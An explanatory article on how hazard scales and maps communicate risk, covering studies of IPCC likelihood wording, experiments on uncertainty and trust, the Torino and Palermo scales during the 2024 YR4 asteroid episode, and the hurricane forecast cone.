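# Hazard scales and maps for communicating catastrophic and technological risks to the public

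## What hazard scales and hazard maps show, and how their success is measured

A hazard scale is an ordered set of levels, usually numbered or coloured, that rates how serious a danger is. A hazard map shows where a danger may strike, and how strongly or how probably. Weather services, geological surveys, nuclear regulators and astronomers publish these simplified formats because most people who need a warning lack the time and training to read the analysis behind it. In recent years researchers have proposed similar formats for risks from advanced artificial intelligence, although nobody can calculate the likelihood of those risks the way astronomers calculate an orbit.

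Engineers in an imaginary river town estimate a 1% chance of a serious flood in any year. They could publish that figure, a colour (say orange, the third of four levels), or a street map with blue shading over the ground the flood would cover. Residents can compare the figure with other risks, but it doesn't show which streets would flood or how deep the water would be. The colour gives them a rank, and the town can attach an instruction to it ("move your car uphill"), but they can no longer tell a probable small flood from an improbable large one. The map shows where the flood would reach, but a house ten metres outside the blue has almost the same chance of flooding as a house just inside it. Researchers use the term "containment error" for reading the edge of such an area as the border between danger and safety.

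### What a level or a shade stands for

Likelihood is how probable an event is within a stated period. Severity is how much harm the event does if it happens. The period matters because a 1% chance each year comes to about 26% over a thirty-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰), if the years are independent. Many scales merge likelihood and severity into one level, sometimes using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other.

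Analysts can be unsure of both quantities. Sixty years of river records might be consistent with an annual flood chance anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, and the water in the station car park might be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5 metres deep. Better records would narrow those ranges, but analysts still couldn't tell which year the flood will come. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) uses the distinction between direct uncertainty about the number itself, often expressed as a range, and indirect uncertainty about the quality of the underlying evidence. A single coloured level can show neither unless its designers add a second mark for confidence.

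Scales also differ in what they rate. An earthquake's magnitude rates an event that has happened, and seismologists can check it against their instruments. An avalanche bulletin rates the danger forecast for a given day and slope. One quiet day is little evidence of whether the rating was right, but over hundreds of days a forecaster can count how often avalanches followed each level. A national terror alert rates a general state of danger rather than a particular event. It is very hard to judge whether such an alert was right, because a year without an attack could reflect a low threat, a high threat that the police contained, or luck.

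On an ordinal scale, the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so orange is worse than yellow by an unspecified amount. Averaging or subtracting such levels is meaningless, even when they are numbered. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, often ten. If the factor is ten and Q₀ is the quantity at level 0, then level L stands for Q₀ × 10ᴸ. Earthquake magnitude is logarithmic, and each whole step means about 32 times as much energy. Readers who assume that each step adds the same amount will underestimate the difference between a magnitude 5 earthquake and a magnitude 7 earthquake, which releases roughly a thousand times as much energy.

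Hazard maps come in two designs. Both start from a curve, estimated for each place, that gives the yearly chance of exceeding each possible intensity, such as each depth of water. One design fixes the probability and shows the intensity. In the imaginary town, the flood with a 1% yearly chance puts 1.2 metres of water at the station and 0.3 metres at the school. The other design fixes the intensity and shows the probability. The yearly chance of more than half a metre of water is 3% at the station and 0.6% at the school. An engineer choosing the height of a wall needs the map of depths, while a family deciding whether to buy insurance is probably better off with the map of chances. Someone who mistakes one design for the other can badly misjudge the hazard, even if the map is accurate.

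### How researchers judge success

Researchers use at least five measures of success, and a format can do well on one while failing another. Comprehension is whether readers understand the format as its makers intended. Perceived risk is how dangerous readers then feel the situation to be. Trust may be in the information or in whoever issued it, and one can change without the other. Decision quality is whether people choose sensibly given what anyone could have known at the time, regardless of the outcome. Behaviour is what people do, such as leave, stay, buy insurance or ignore the information.

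A person can fully understand a 3% chance and be unconcerned, or be frightened and either do nothing or flee a safe house and block the road for those who need it. Agencies guard public trust closely, but it may lead to less action than they hope. In pooled experiments with 3,761 participants, *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports that a manipulation raised trust in science but had no significant effect on people's intentions to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear a mask or accept a vaccine. These experiments measured intentions rather than behavior. Most of the general experiments on stating uncertainty measure comprehension or trust, on a screen, within minutes of reading.

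### Likelihood words, with and without numbers

The best-studied scale of this sort is the set of seven likelihood phrases used in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The phrases range from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%). They form an ordinal scale with a published key, like colour-coded levels with a legend.

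In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand probability terms as the IPCC defines them. They gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. One group saw only the sentences, while another could click to open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time. The researchers counted a reader's range as consistent with the IPCC's only if both ends fell within the IPCC's range.

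| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Consistent ranges, no table | Consistent ranges, table one click away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| More likely than not | above 50% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, and most of the remaining ranges for the first four phrases overlapped the official ones. For "very unlikely", about half the ranges did not overlap at all. The wording of the sentences may explain some of these misses. To balance the design, the researchers had reversed several statements, which made some confusing, such as the claim that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. But people erred towards the middle at both ends of the scale, interpreting high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher.

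A far larger study followed, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes how one group read IPCC sentences with the table supplied separately, while the other saw the numbers in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Readers in every sample interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to a summary by Fordham University, where Budescu teaches. Putting the numbers in the sentence improved understanding in every sample and doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. The overall rate of correct readings rose from 27% to 40%, according to *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item from FERN, a food and environment reporting network.

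The position of the key therefore matters a good deal, which is a problem for any scale whose legend is on another web page. Even with the correct range printed alongside the phrase, about six readings in ten were still wrong. One of the researchers told reporters that people let their opinions colour what they read. The cut-off points may also contribute to the errors. Budescu also reported an attempt to redraw them, using the meanings that American respondents gave the four phrases in daily life. Tested on the British and Australian answers, the redrawn categories matched around 40% of readings, against 26% for the IPCC's own. That gain was about as large as the gain from printing the numbers.

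Newer work also suggests that words alone convey probability poorly. Kucharski's *CAPphrase*, a dataset released in 2026, contains the percentages that more than 5,000 people assigned to 19 phrases in an online quiz. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, also by Kucharski, reports that they disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British intelligence analysts officially use for a 40–50% chance. The participants were volunteers who like quizzes about probability, so the general public may well do worse. More than half of their answers were multiples of ten, which leaves little room to distinguish between chances below 10%, where most catastrophic risks fall.

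European drug leaflets reserve "rare" for side effects in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. When people were asked to put a number on the word, they gave 10% on average, which is at least a hundred times too high, according to a review of health studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*.

The wording used for a small probability can also affect how people judge the science behind it. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared negative phrases such as "unlikely" with equivalent positive ones such as "a small probability" in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. Participants thought the negative wording reflected less agreement among scientists and weaker evidence. Labelling the lowest level of a hazard scale "unlikely" could therefore lower people's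 opinion of the science as well as their estimate of the danger.

Numerical probabilities are also hard to communicate, because numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, varies widely among adults. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, or 1 in 32. A highly numerate reader can see that these are equivalent, while a less numerate reader is more likely to go by the impression each gives. On a scale from 0 to 100, 3.1 seems close to zero, but "1 in 32" brings to mind one pupil picked from a school class, and it puts the bad outcome first. Ratios are also harder to compare, because a larger second number means a smaller danger. It takes more thought to see that 1 in 43 is safer than 1 in 32 than to see that 2.3% is safer than 3.1%. Few readers would guess that the ratio refers to possible orbits that fit the observations, rather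 than to asteroids. An agency that switches between formats from one bulletin to the next can make an unchanged risk seem to have changed.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often leave out the range around an estimate for fear of looking incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text on British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and the rest read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 for the figure alone and 4.31 with the range, a difference that could be due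 to chance. With the vague sentence, it fell to 3.51. Trust in the report's writers averaged 4.55 for the figure alone, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the sentence.

When the researchers pooled the four online experiments, they found that numerical ranges slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, and reduced trust in the source by a negligible 0.03. The explicit verbal statement reduced them by 0.55 and 0.21. Two smaller results also matter for designing warnings. Doubling or halving the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, so readers seem to notice uncertainty without taking in how much there is. Readers also did not notice the word "estimated", the usual hedge in news reports.

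The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain but did not trust it less. This result may not apply to hazard forecasts, mainly because the article reported current unemployment rather than a prediction. The readers had also chosen to take part, and the range was narrow.

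Kerr and colleagues partly filled that gap. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care. Some were also given a range of 10% to 34%, which may have slightly lowered trust in the number without affecting trust in its source. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, compared figures for current and projected deaths and found that giving a range had a similarly minimal effect for both. Vague statements of uncertainty again did worse than ranges.

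The wider literature mostly agrees. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the 28 found no effect in either direction. However, most of those studies used invented communicators, which have no reputation to lose. The kind of uncertainty also matters. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found a slight gain in credibility when communicators admitted gaps in knowledge (0.09 standard deviations) and a slight negative effect when they reported that experts disagree (0.12). The reassuring results about numerical ranges may therefore not apply to a danger on which experts openly disagree.

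Nearly all of these experiments measured trust only once, right after a single message. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an exception, a study of COVID-19 vaccines by Batteux and colleagues. They first gave people either a confident or an uncertain message about how well a vaccine worked, and later showed them evidence that it worked less well than stated. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among people who had heard the uncertain message first. Hazard forecasts change often, sometimes within days, so this finding may be more relevant to them than any of the one-off measurements.

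## The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

The Torino scale rates, from 0 to 10, the danger that a known asteroid or comet will hit Earth. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designed it, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999 at a meeting in Turin, Italy. Astronomers needed such a scale. In March 1998 the Minor Planet Center, the clearing house for asteroid observations, had announced that it could not rule out an impact by asteroid 1997 XF11 in 2028. Perozzi (2016), in *The Near-Earth Asteroid Risk Communication Days Report*, describes the intense media coverage that followed and concedes that astronomers then lacked the methods to support or dismiss such a statement. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), astronomers were embarrassed again when they announced, and quickly withdrew, a prediction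 that asteroid 1999 AN10 might hit Earth.

### From an orbit to a level

An asteroid's level on the Torino scale depends on the probability of an impact and the impact's energy. Every measured position has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the observations. The probability is roughly the share of those orbits that lead to an impact.

An asteroid's impact energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. Astronomers know the speed well from the orbit, but they infer the mass from the brightness. The mass is therefore uncertain, because a small pale rock can reflect as much sunlight as a large dark one. In January 2025 they estimated that asteroid 2024 YR4 was 40 to 90 metres across. A 56-metre rock with a density of 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre, striking at 17 kilometres per second, releases about 8 megatons (the energy of 8 million tonnes of TNT). Mass grows with the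 cube of the diameter, so the estimated diameters give energies from about 3 to 34 megatons.

Binzel plotted probability on one axis and energy on the other, both logarithmic, and divided the chart into regions like those of a risk matrix, but with some slanted boundaries. The energies fall into three bands: localised destruction (roughly 1 to 100 megatons), regional devastation (100 to 100,000) and global catastrophe (anything larger). Every plausible size for 2024 YR4 put its impact energy in the first band, so uncertainty about its size did not affect its level.

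| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Chance of collision effectively zero, or object too small to do much damage |
| 1 | Green | Routine discovery, no unusual danger |
| 2 | Yellow | Somewhat close pass, collision very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of localised destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of regional devastation |
| 5 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
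| 6 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 7 | Orange | Very close encounter with a large object, still uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 8, 9, 10 | Red | Certain collision with local, regional or global effects |

An object smaller than about 20 metres rates 0 on the Torino scale however likely it is to hit Earth, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on a search for the asteroid in old images. A larger object rates 0 only if its impact probability is below a threshold, which starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls as size increases. In the abstract of *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, Binzel equated level 1 with the chance that any object of the same size will hit in a given year, and defined "certain" as a probability above 99%.

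Localised destruction appears only at levels 3 and 8 of the Torino scale, so a 60-metre asteroid is rated 3 whether its chance of hitting is 1% or 90%. The levels also do not rank expected harm. A certain hit by a small asteroid is rated 8, higher than a 50% chance of a global catastrophe, which is rated 7 at most.

The Torino level also doesn't depend on how soon the impact would happen, according to the scale's page on the website of NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS). Binzel's remedy was to report the date next to the level. The omission of timing from the scale confuses even specialist reporters. *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, a Space.com article, lists the timing of the impact as part of what the scale measures.

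### New words for the same numbers

Soon after the Torino scale was adopted, critics complained that it was scaring people, and Binzel came to blame the wording (Rayl, 2005, *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*). The original text described level 1 as "meriting careful monitoring", which astronomers took to mean that they should keep tracking the object, but other people took to mean that scientists were worried. The new text describes a level 1 object as "a routine discovery".

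For levels 2 to 4, the wording changed from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". The new text also stresses that further observations will most likely lower the level to 0. At levels 3 and 4, it adds that the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. Binzel and three co-authors published the revision in a book chapter in late 2004, and MIT announced it in April 2005. Binzel said in MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* that the calculations that determine the level were "exactly the same".

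Rewording a scale without recalculating it keeps old and new ratings comparable and protects astronomers from the accusation that they redefined a danger to make it look smaller. But the improved wording is in the scale's key, while a headline gives just "level 3" or "yellow", so readers have to look up the rest. Binzel accepted this and compared the scale to a decoder ring. In Budescu's experiments on the IPCC's likelihood phrases, a table one click away helped readers only a little, which suggests that many people will not look.

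Binzel consulted dozens of astronomers over nearly a year. Neither Rayl nor MIT News mentions any test of the new text on lay readers, so the claim that it is clearer rests largely on the astronomers' judgement of how the public had reacted. The revised scale had its first serious trial almost immediately, when the asteroid Apophis was rated level 4 for a week or less in December 2004. Binzel left others to judge how well the new scale had worked. Few further trials followed, because objects are rarely rated above level 1. Before 2024, the only other object rated that high was 2004 VD17, which was at level 2 for three months in 2006.

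### Eight weeks in 2025

ATLAS, a NASA-funded sky survey, discovered 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid passed Earth. NASA later asked Todd Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at the agency, to review what followed, and he interviewed 36 specialists. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that the first estimates gave the asteroid about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032.

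Three teams calculate impact probabilities independently: CNEOS in California, ESA's coordination centre near Rome, and an Italian group called NEODyS. Their first figures agreed to within 20% but fell on either side of a boundary on the scale, so the two European teams rated the asteroid level 1 while CNEOS rated it 0. CNEOS moved to level 1 on 29 December. Asteroids reach that level two or three times a year, and nearly all soon drop back to 0.

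The estimated impact probability of 2024 YR4 kept rising, and by 21 January CNEOS put it at 0.55%. Soon afterwards the three teams' estimates were 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89%, all still below 1%. At 1%, an object of this size moves directly from level 1 to level 3, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and specialists endorsed by the United Nations, has to issue a notification. The teams met on 22 and 23 January to compare how they weighted the data. According to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, the slides of a talk by Farnocchia, who led the CNEOS calculations, they agreed that minor differences were acceptable but that all of them should cross 1% at the same time. They did so on 27 January. The date of the move to level 3 therefore probably depended partly on coordination as well as on new observations.

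Perozzi had described what can happen when institutions publish different numbers near a threshold. After an earthquake destroyed the Italian town of Amatrice in August 2016, Italy's geophysics institute gave the magnitude as 6.0 and the US Geological Survey as 6.2. A rumour spread that the institute had lowered its figure so that the state could avoid paying compensation, which was supposedly due only for magnitudes of 6.1 or more. The rumour was hard to dispel because a 2012 bill had contained that threshold, although parliament later dropped it.

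On 29 January, IAWN issued its first notification outside an exercise, giving an impact probability of 1.3%. On 18 February, CNEOS's estimate reached 3.1%, while the other two teams had 2.8% and 2.3%, so the commonly quoted peak is the highest of the three. New measurements that evening pointed to 2.5%. By 21 February the probability was below 1%, and on 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. Between 27 January and the peak, the probability roughly tripled while the Torino level stayed at 3, so the public could follow the change only through the percentage.

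The scale also covers only impacts on Earth. After 2024 YR4 returned to level 0, its chance of hitting the Moon on the same day in 2032 rose to 4.3% by June 2025, higher than its chance of hitting Earth had ever been. NASA's planetary defence office and IAWN have no mandate to monitor lunar impacts. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) still used the 4.3% figure in January 2026. In its simulations, the impact released about 6.5 megatons of energy, left a crater about a kilometre wide and threw some 100,000 tonnes of debris out of the Moon's gravity. A small part of that debris would reach Earth as meteors within a century. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), published a month later, described the chance of a lunar impact as non-zero and noted that one could have consequences for people on Earth.

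### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Earth moves along its orbit by its own diameter about every seven minutes, as Perozzi points out, so an asteroid that crosses the orbit hits only if it arrives within a window of about that length. Eight years ahead, and with only a few days of observations, nobody can time an arrival that closely. Imagine all the places where the asteroid might be on the day as a long, thin strip in space, and suppose for simplicity that every part of the strip is equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres across. If the strip is L kilometres long, the probability of an impact is

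P = 13,000 / L while Earth lies on the strip, and P = 0 once it does not.

New observations shrink the strip towards the place where the asteroid will actually be, whether it will hit Earth or miss by 200,000 kilometres.

| Length of strip | Asteroid that will miss | Asteroid that will hit |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000,000 km | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1,300,000 km | 1% | 1% |
| 420,000 km | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 300,000 km | 0% | 4.3% |
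| 26,000 km | 0% | 50% |

In the first three rows, Earth lies on both strips and takes up a growing share of each, so the correct impact probability rises for both asteroids. Nobody could yet tell the two apart. In the fourth row, the strip extends only 150,000 kilometres either side of its centre, so it no longer reaches Earth, which is 200,000 kilometres from that centre. In reality, an asteroid is more likely to pass near the middle of its strip than near the ends, which is why the impact probability for 2024 YR4 fell over several days rather than all at once.

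The rise in 2024 YR4's impact probability was still meaningful. If the figures are well calibrated, about 31 of every 1,000 asteroids rated at 3.1% will hit, compared with one in every 2,000 rated at 0.05%. The current probability also equals the average of its possible later values, weighted by how likely each is. For a hundred asteroids at 1%, about ninety-nine of the probabilities will eventually fall to zero and one will rise to 100%. Someone who concluded from 2024 YR4 that these probabilities always fall to zero would be wrong about the asteroid that hits.

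Specialists anticipated that the estimated impact probability might rise before falling. In mid-January Farnocchia told Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, that it had a 70% chance of passing 1%. He had simulated astronomers' next observations using orbits that fitted the existing data. On 22 January Paul Chodas, the director of CNEOS, thought the probability might reach 4 or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

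On 4 February, two weeks before the impact probability peaked, Farnocchia showed an IAWN meeting in Vienna simulations of how it might change. It would most likely end up below 0.1%, but in the worst case it passed 20%. A 20% chance would still have been Torino 3. The asteroid would fade from view in the spring and not return until 2028, so the world might have had to live with such a figure for three years. The probability did end up below 0.1%, though one case can't show whether he had the odds right.

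### The Palermo scale and the background risk

Chesley, Chodas, Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans proposed a second scale in 2002, named after Palermo and meant for specialists. It compares an asteroid with the background, which is the chance that some other object of at least the same energy hits Earth before the date in question:

PS = log10(P / (f × T)), with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here P is the probability of impact, T the number of years until it would happen, E the energy in megatons, and f the number of impacts of at least that energy expected per year. A value of 0 means that the asteroid is exactly as threatening as the background, and each whole step up or down is a factor of ten. For 2024 YR4 at its peak, P was 0.031, E about 8 and T about 7.8:

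- f = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0057 per year, or one such impact in about 176 years
- f × T ≈ 0.0057 × 7.8 ≈ 0.044
- P / (f × T) ≈ 0.031 / 0.044 ≈ 0.70
- PS = log10(0.70) ≈ −0.16

Even when its risk was highest, at Torino 3, 2024 YR4 was about 70% as likely to hit Earth as some unknown object of the same or greater energy in the same period. For the early impact probability of 0.05%, the formula gives about −1.96, just above the −2 threshold at which the three teams alert one another and check their results before publishing.

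The negative sign of 2024 YR4's Palermo rating is not very reliable. Uncertainty in the asteroid's size alone moves the rating from about −0.5 (for 40 metres) to +0.3 (for 90 metres). The background rate is a bigger problem, because Farnocchia's slides give an average of about 5,000 years between impacts of this size, while the formula implies 176. He used his figure to show how unusual the event was. If one in a hundred asteroids that reach a 1% impact probability goes on to hit, and hits come every 5,000 years, then an asteroid should reach 1% about once in 50 years. Putting his rate into the Palermo formula gives about +1.3, or twenty times the background. The statement that 2024 YR4 never rose above the background is correct under the 2002 formula but may be wrong for the actual impact rate.

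In December 2004, astronomers briefly estimated that the asteroid Apophis had an almost 3% chance of hitting Earth in 2029, but later observations ruled that impact out. The Palermo value comes from Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*.

| | Apophis, 2004 | 2024 YR4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak probability | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Diameter | about 335 m | about 60 m |
| Time until possible impact | about 24 years | about 8 years |
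| Torino | 4 | 3 |
| Palermo | 1.10 | about −0.16 |

Apophis and 2024 YR4 reached adjacent levels on the Torino scale, with Apophis the higher. Their Palermo ratings differ by 1.26, which means the risk from Apophis relative to the background was about 18 times greater, mainly because objects of its size hit much less often. Under the revised Torino wording, however, 2024 YR4 merited public attention, while Apophis merited attention only from astronomers because its possible impact in 2029 was more than ten years away.

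A Palermo value helps an astronomer decide which of many objects to observe first. It would be of little use in a newspaper, where readers could take a negative value such as −0.16 to mean there is no risk. Binzel objected that someone still has to interpret the number, whereas a Torino level already includes an interpretation. But the Torino level leaves out the timing and most of the information about probability. By convention, Palermo values between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring, which is almost the same wording that Binzel had to remove from Torino level 1.

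### What NASA published and what it held back

Astronomers had long argued about whether to publish early odds. In the summer of 2002, a reporter found a possible 2019 collision with asteroid 2002 NT7 on NASA's web pages, and the story spread widely before new observations ruled out the impact within days. Some astronomers wanted to withhold such odds until they had more data. An interviewee in Salon's *Why do the odds of asteroids hitting Earth keep fluctuating* (2025) gives a practical argument against secrecy, which is that the observations are public, so anyone with the skill can calculate the orbit and announce the result. Binzel's working group decided that odds should be published after a few days of checking, though he expected reporters to describe a withdrawn 1-in-50 chance as a mistake.

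In 2025 NASA published the impact probability and the Torino level but at first said little else, because it feared dramatising a risk that would probably fade. It also chose not to publish a specific impact corridor, the line of places where the asteroid could hit. The official notifications listed the regions at risk only in general terms. On 29 January Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defence officer, asked outside organisations not to publish a corridor either, because it would have large errors and the impact probability would likely soon fall.

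The main reason was that a corridor leaves out the wide stretch of space through which the asteroid could pass safely. This is a weakness of such maps. A corridor assumes that the asteroid hits, so when the chance of a hit is 1%, the map omits the other 99% of outcomes. Someone who finds their city under the line can easily forget that the map assumes an impact.

Corridor maps reached the press anyway. An amateur scientist posted one online that was based on correct data and fairly accurate at the time. A newspaper then redrew the corridor on another map, placing it over several countries that the original had not touched, and some minor newspapers copied the error. Because of NASA's decision, readers had no detailed official map to check it against. In 2016, Perozzi had asked how to handle half-public corridors without feeding conspiracy theories. He also noted that detailed disaster maps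 from a 2015 exercise had stayed online without anyone using them for doomsday stories, but that exercise used an invented asteroid, and a real one evidently attracted more interest.

Reporters often asked why the impact probability kept changing. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of a miss, and that more data were on the way. This was accurate but didn't explain why the next figure might well be higher. The simulations showed why, and Borzych credits them with helping officials to advise NASA's leadership. Publishing a plain version of them in January might have answered reporters' question in advance. Borzych also found that NASA needed internal approval for what it released online, and that ESA's slightly earlier releases gave a few outlets the impression that NASA was not involved. CNEOS suggested a web page of basic facts, approved in advance.

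Borzych judged the episode "generally a public relations success". Most of the coverage was factual, and only a small fraction sensational. But his review is NASA's assessment of its own work. He relied on press articles, emails and interviews with specialists, and did not ask members of the public what they thought "level 3" or "3.1%" meant.

Even professionals followed the Torino levels only loosely. In past exercises, planning to deflect an asteroid had started at level 1, which Borzych considers premature in practice. When 2024 YR4 was at level 3, it met the agreed criteria for space agencies to begin planning a mission (an impact probability above 1%, a diameter above 50 metres and less than 50 years until the possible impact), but on 5 February their advisory group decided to wait until about the end of April. Astronomers who measure asteroids' size and composition do not routinely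 watch the risk lists, and some learned of the level 1 rating too late to observe 2024 YR4 in the week after its discovery, when it was still bright enough for their instruments. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii, for example, could have observed it only until 2 January. NASA and its partners have since tested automatic alerts at level 1.

### Objections and rival scales

Perozzi's report came out of a meeting that ESA held near Rome in October 2015 with scientists and journalists. Its criticism of the existing scales consists of open questions about whether astronomers need better scales of energy and risk, whether they can avoid probabilities altogether, and whether trying to be more understandable merely creates more opportunities for misunderstanding. The evidence is anecdotal. One parent wrote to ESA's centre repeatedly after seeing its public table of risky asteroids, to ask whether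 any would hit. Staff replied that none was certain to hit and that the probabilities were very small. The parent thanked them, but later wrote again to ask why people on social media kept saying that a huge asteroid was on its way.

One of the guidelines the journalist Stuart Clark gave the meeting was "Don't caveat statements". That advice fits poorly with experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, in which giving a numerical range reduced trust very little and only vague hedging reduced it substantially.

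A 2014 workshop report recommended that IAWN adopt a new scale without probabilities, the Broomfield Hazard Scale, which would describe the effects of an impact. IAWN (2016) repeats the proposal alongside a single probability threshold of 1% for notifying the public. Under this system, 2024 YR4's rating would have changed only if its estimated size did. The public would have heard in late January that the asteroid was a threat and in late February that it was not. People would not have had to follow daily changes in the impact probability, but anyone who wanted to know how worried to be would still have needed that figure.

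In *Utilizing Risk to Define Thresholds for Impact Threat Response Actions*, Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2016) object that both the Torino and Palermo scales use energy as a stand-in for consequences, so an eight-megaton impact gets the same rating over the open Atlantic as over Lagos. They propose calculating the risk itself and using it to decide when to start observing, evacuating or deflecting. Their approach needs the impact corridor, so in the early weeks the large errors that led NASA to withhold the corridor would also affect the result.

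In 2003, Brian Marsden of the Minor Planet Center devised another alternative, the Purgatorio Ratio, which compares how much of an object's path astronomers have observed with the time left before the possible impact. It would flag a warning based on a few days of data about an event decades away. This comes close to the second mark for confidence that a single coloured level lacks, although Binzel thought it too needed a scientist to interpret it. According to IAWN's *Supporting Documents* page, many people think a further scale, by a graduate student working with ESA, would serve the public better than Torino or Palermo.

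The Torino scale has outlasted these proposals, partly because NASA has promoted it, and it will soon get more use. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys do. Specialists who spoke to Borzych gave estimates ranging from several new level 1 asteroids a year to one a month, though the telescopes may rule out an impact sooner for many of them.

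## The hurricane forecast cone and the hurricane categories

When a hurricane approaches the United States, many people follow it on the forecast cone, a shape on a map that starts at the storm and widens in the direction of travel. The National Hurricane Center in Miami, part of the US weather service, has published the cone since 2002. In the five days before Hurricane Irma reached the Miami area in 2017, the cone accounted for more than 70% of page views on the Center's website, as Henson reports in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* (2026). The cone shows the forecast for a storm that already exists, and forecasters learn within days whether they were right, whereas the impact corridor for asteroid 2024 YR4 showed where the asteroid would land if it hit Earth at all.

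### From past errors to a shape

Every six hours, the specialist on shift weighs the computer models and decides where the storm's centre will probably be 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours later. The Center draws a circle around each position and then encloses the area that the circles sweep out along the track. The size of the circles comes from the Center's own past mistakes. For each interval, staff measure how far the official forecasts of the past five years were from the storms' actual positions, and they pick the radius that would have contained two-thirds of those errors. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* lists the radii for 2026, including these for the Atlantic:

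| Hours ahead | Radius (nautical miles) | Radius (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 46 |
| 24 | 39 | 72 |
| 48 | 62 | 115 |
| 72 | 95 | 176 |
| 96 | 134 | 248 |
| 120 | 200 | 370 |

The two-thirds figure applies to each circle, so on average one in three storm positions falls outside the circle for its hour. A storm outside its circle can still be inside the cone, for example if it follows the forecast path but runs half a day late.

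The forecast cone uses the same radii for every Atlantic storm in a season, whether or not the models agree on the storm's path. As Hurricane Irma approached Florida, some forecasts took it up the east coast and others up the west coast, but the cone could not show that these two groups of paths were more likely than others. In 2004, forecasters correctly expected Hurricane Jeanne to loop, which turned its cone into a circle and left readers with little idea of where the storm would go next.

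The cone also describes only the storm's centre. It leaves out the storm's size, its rain, the wind away from the centre and the surge, which is seawater pushed ashore by the storm. Damaging winds can reach hundreds of miles from the centre, and surge is often the greatest threat to life, according to *Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research* (2019), a literature review for NOAA, the Center's parent agency. The Center publishes a map of possible surge flooding, but researchers cited in the review found that it was several clicks away from the cone. Since 2011, a note on the graphic has warned that hazardous conditions can occur outside the cone.

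This omission gets worse as forecasts improve, because the cone narrows but hurricanes don't get smaller. The Center's recent forecast errors were smaller, so the Atlantic circles shrank by about 4 to 8% between 2025 and 2026. More of a storm's damage can now fall outside the cone.

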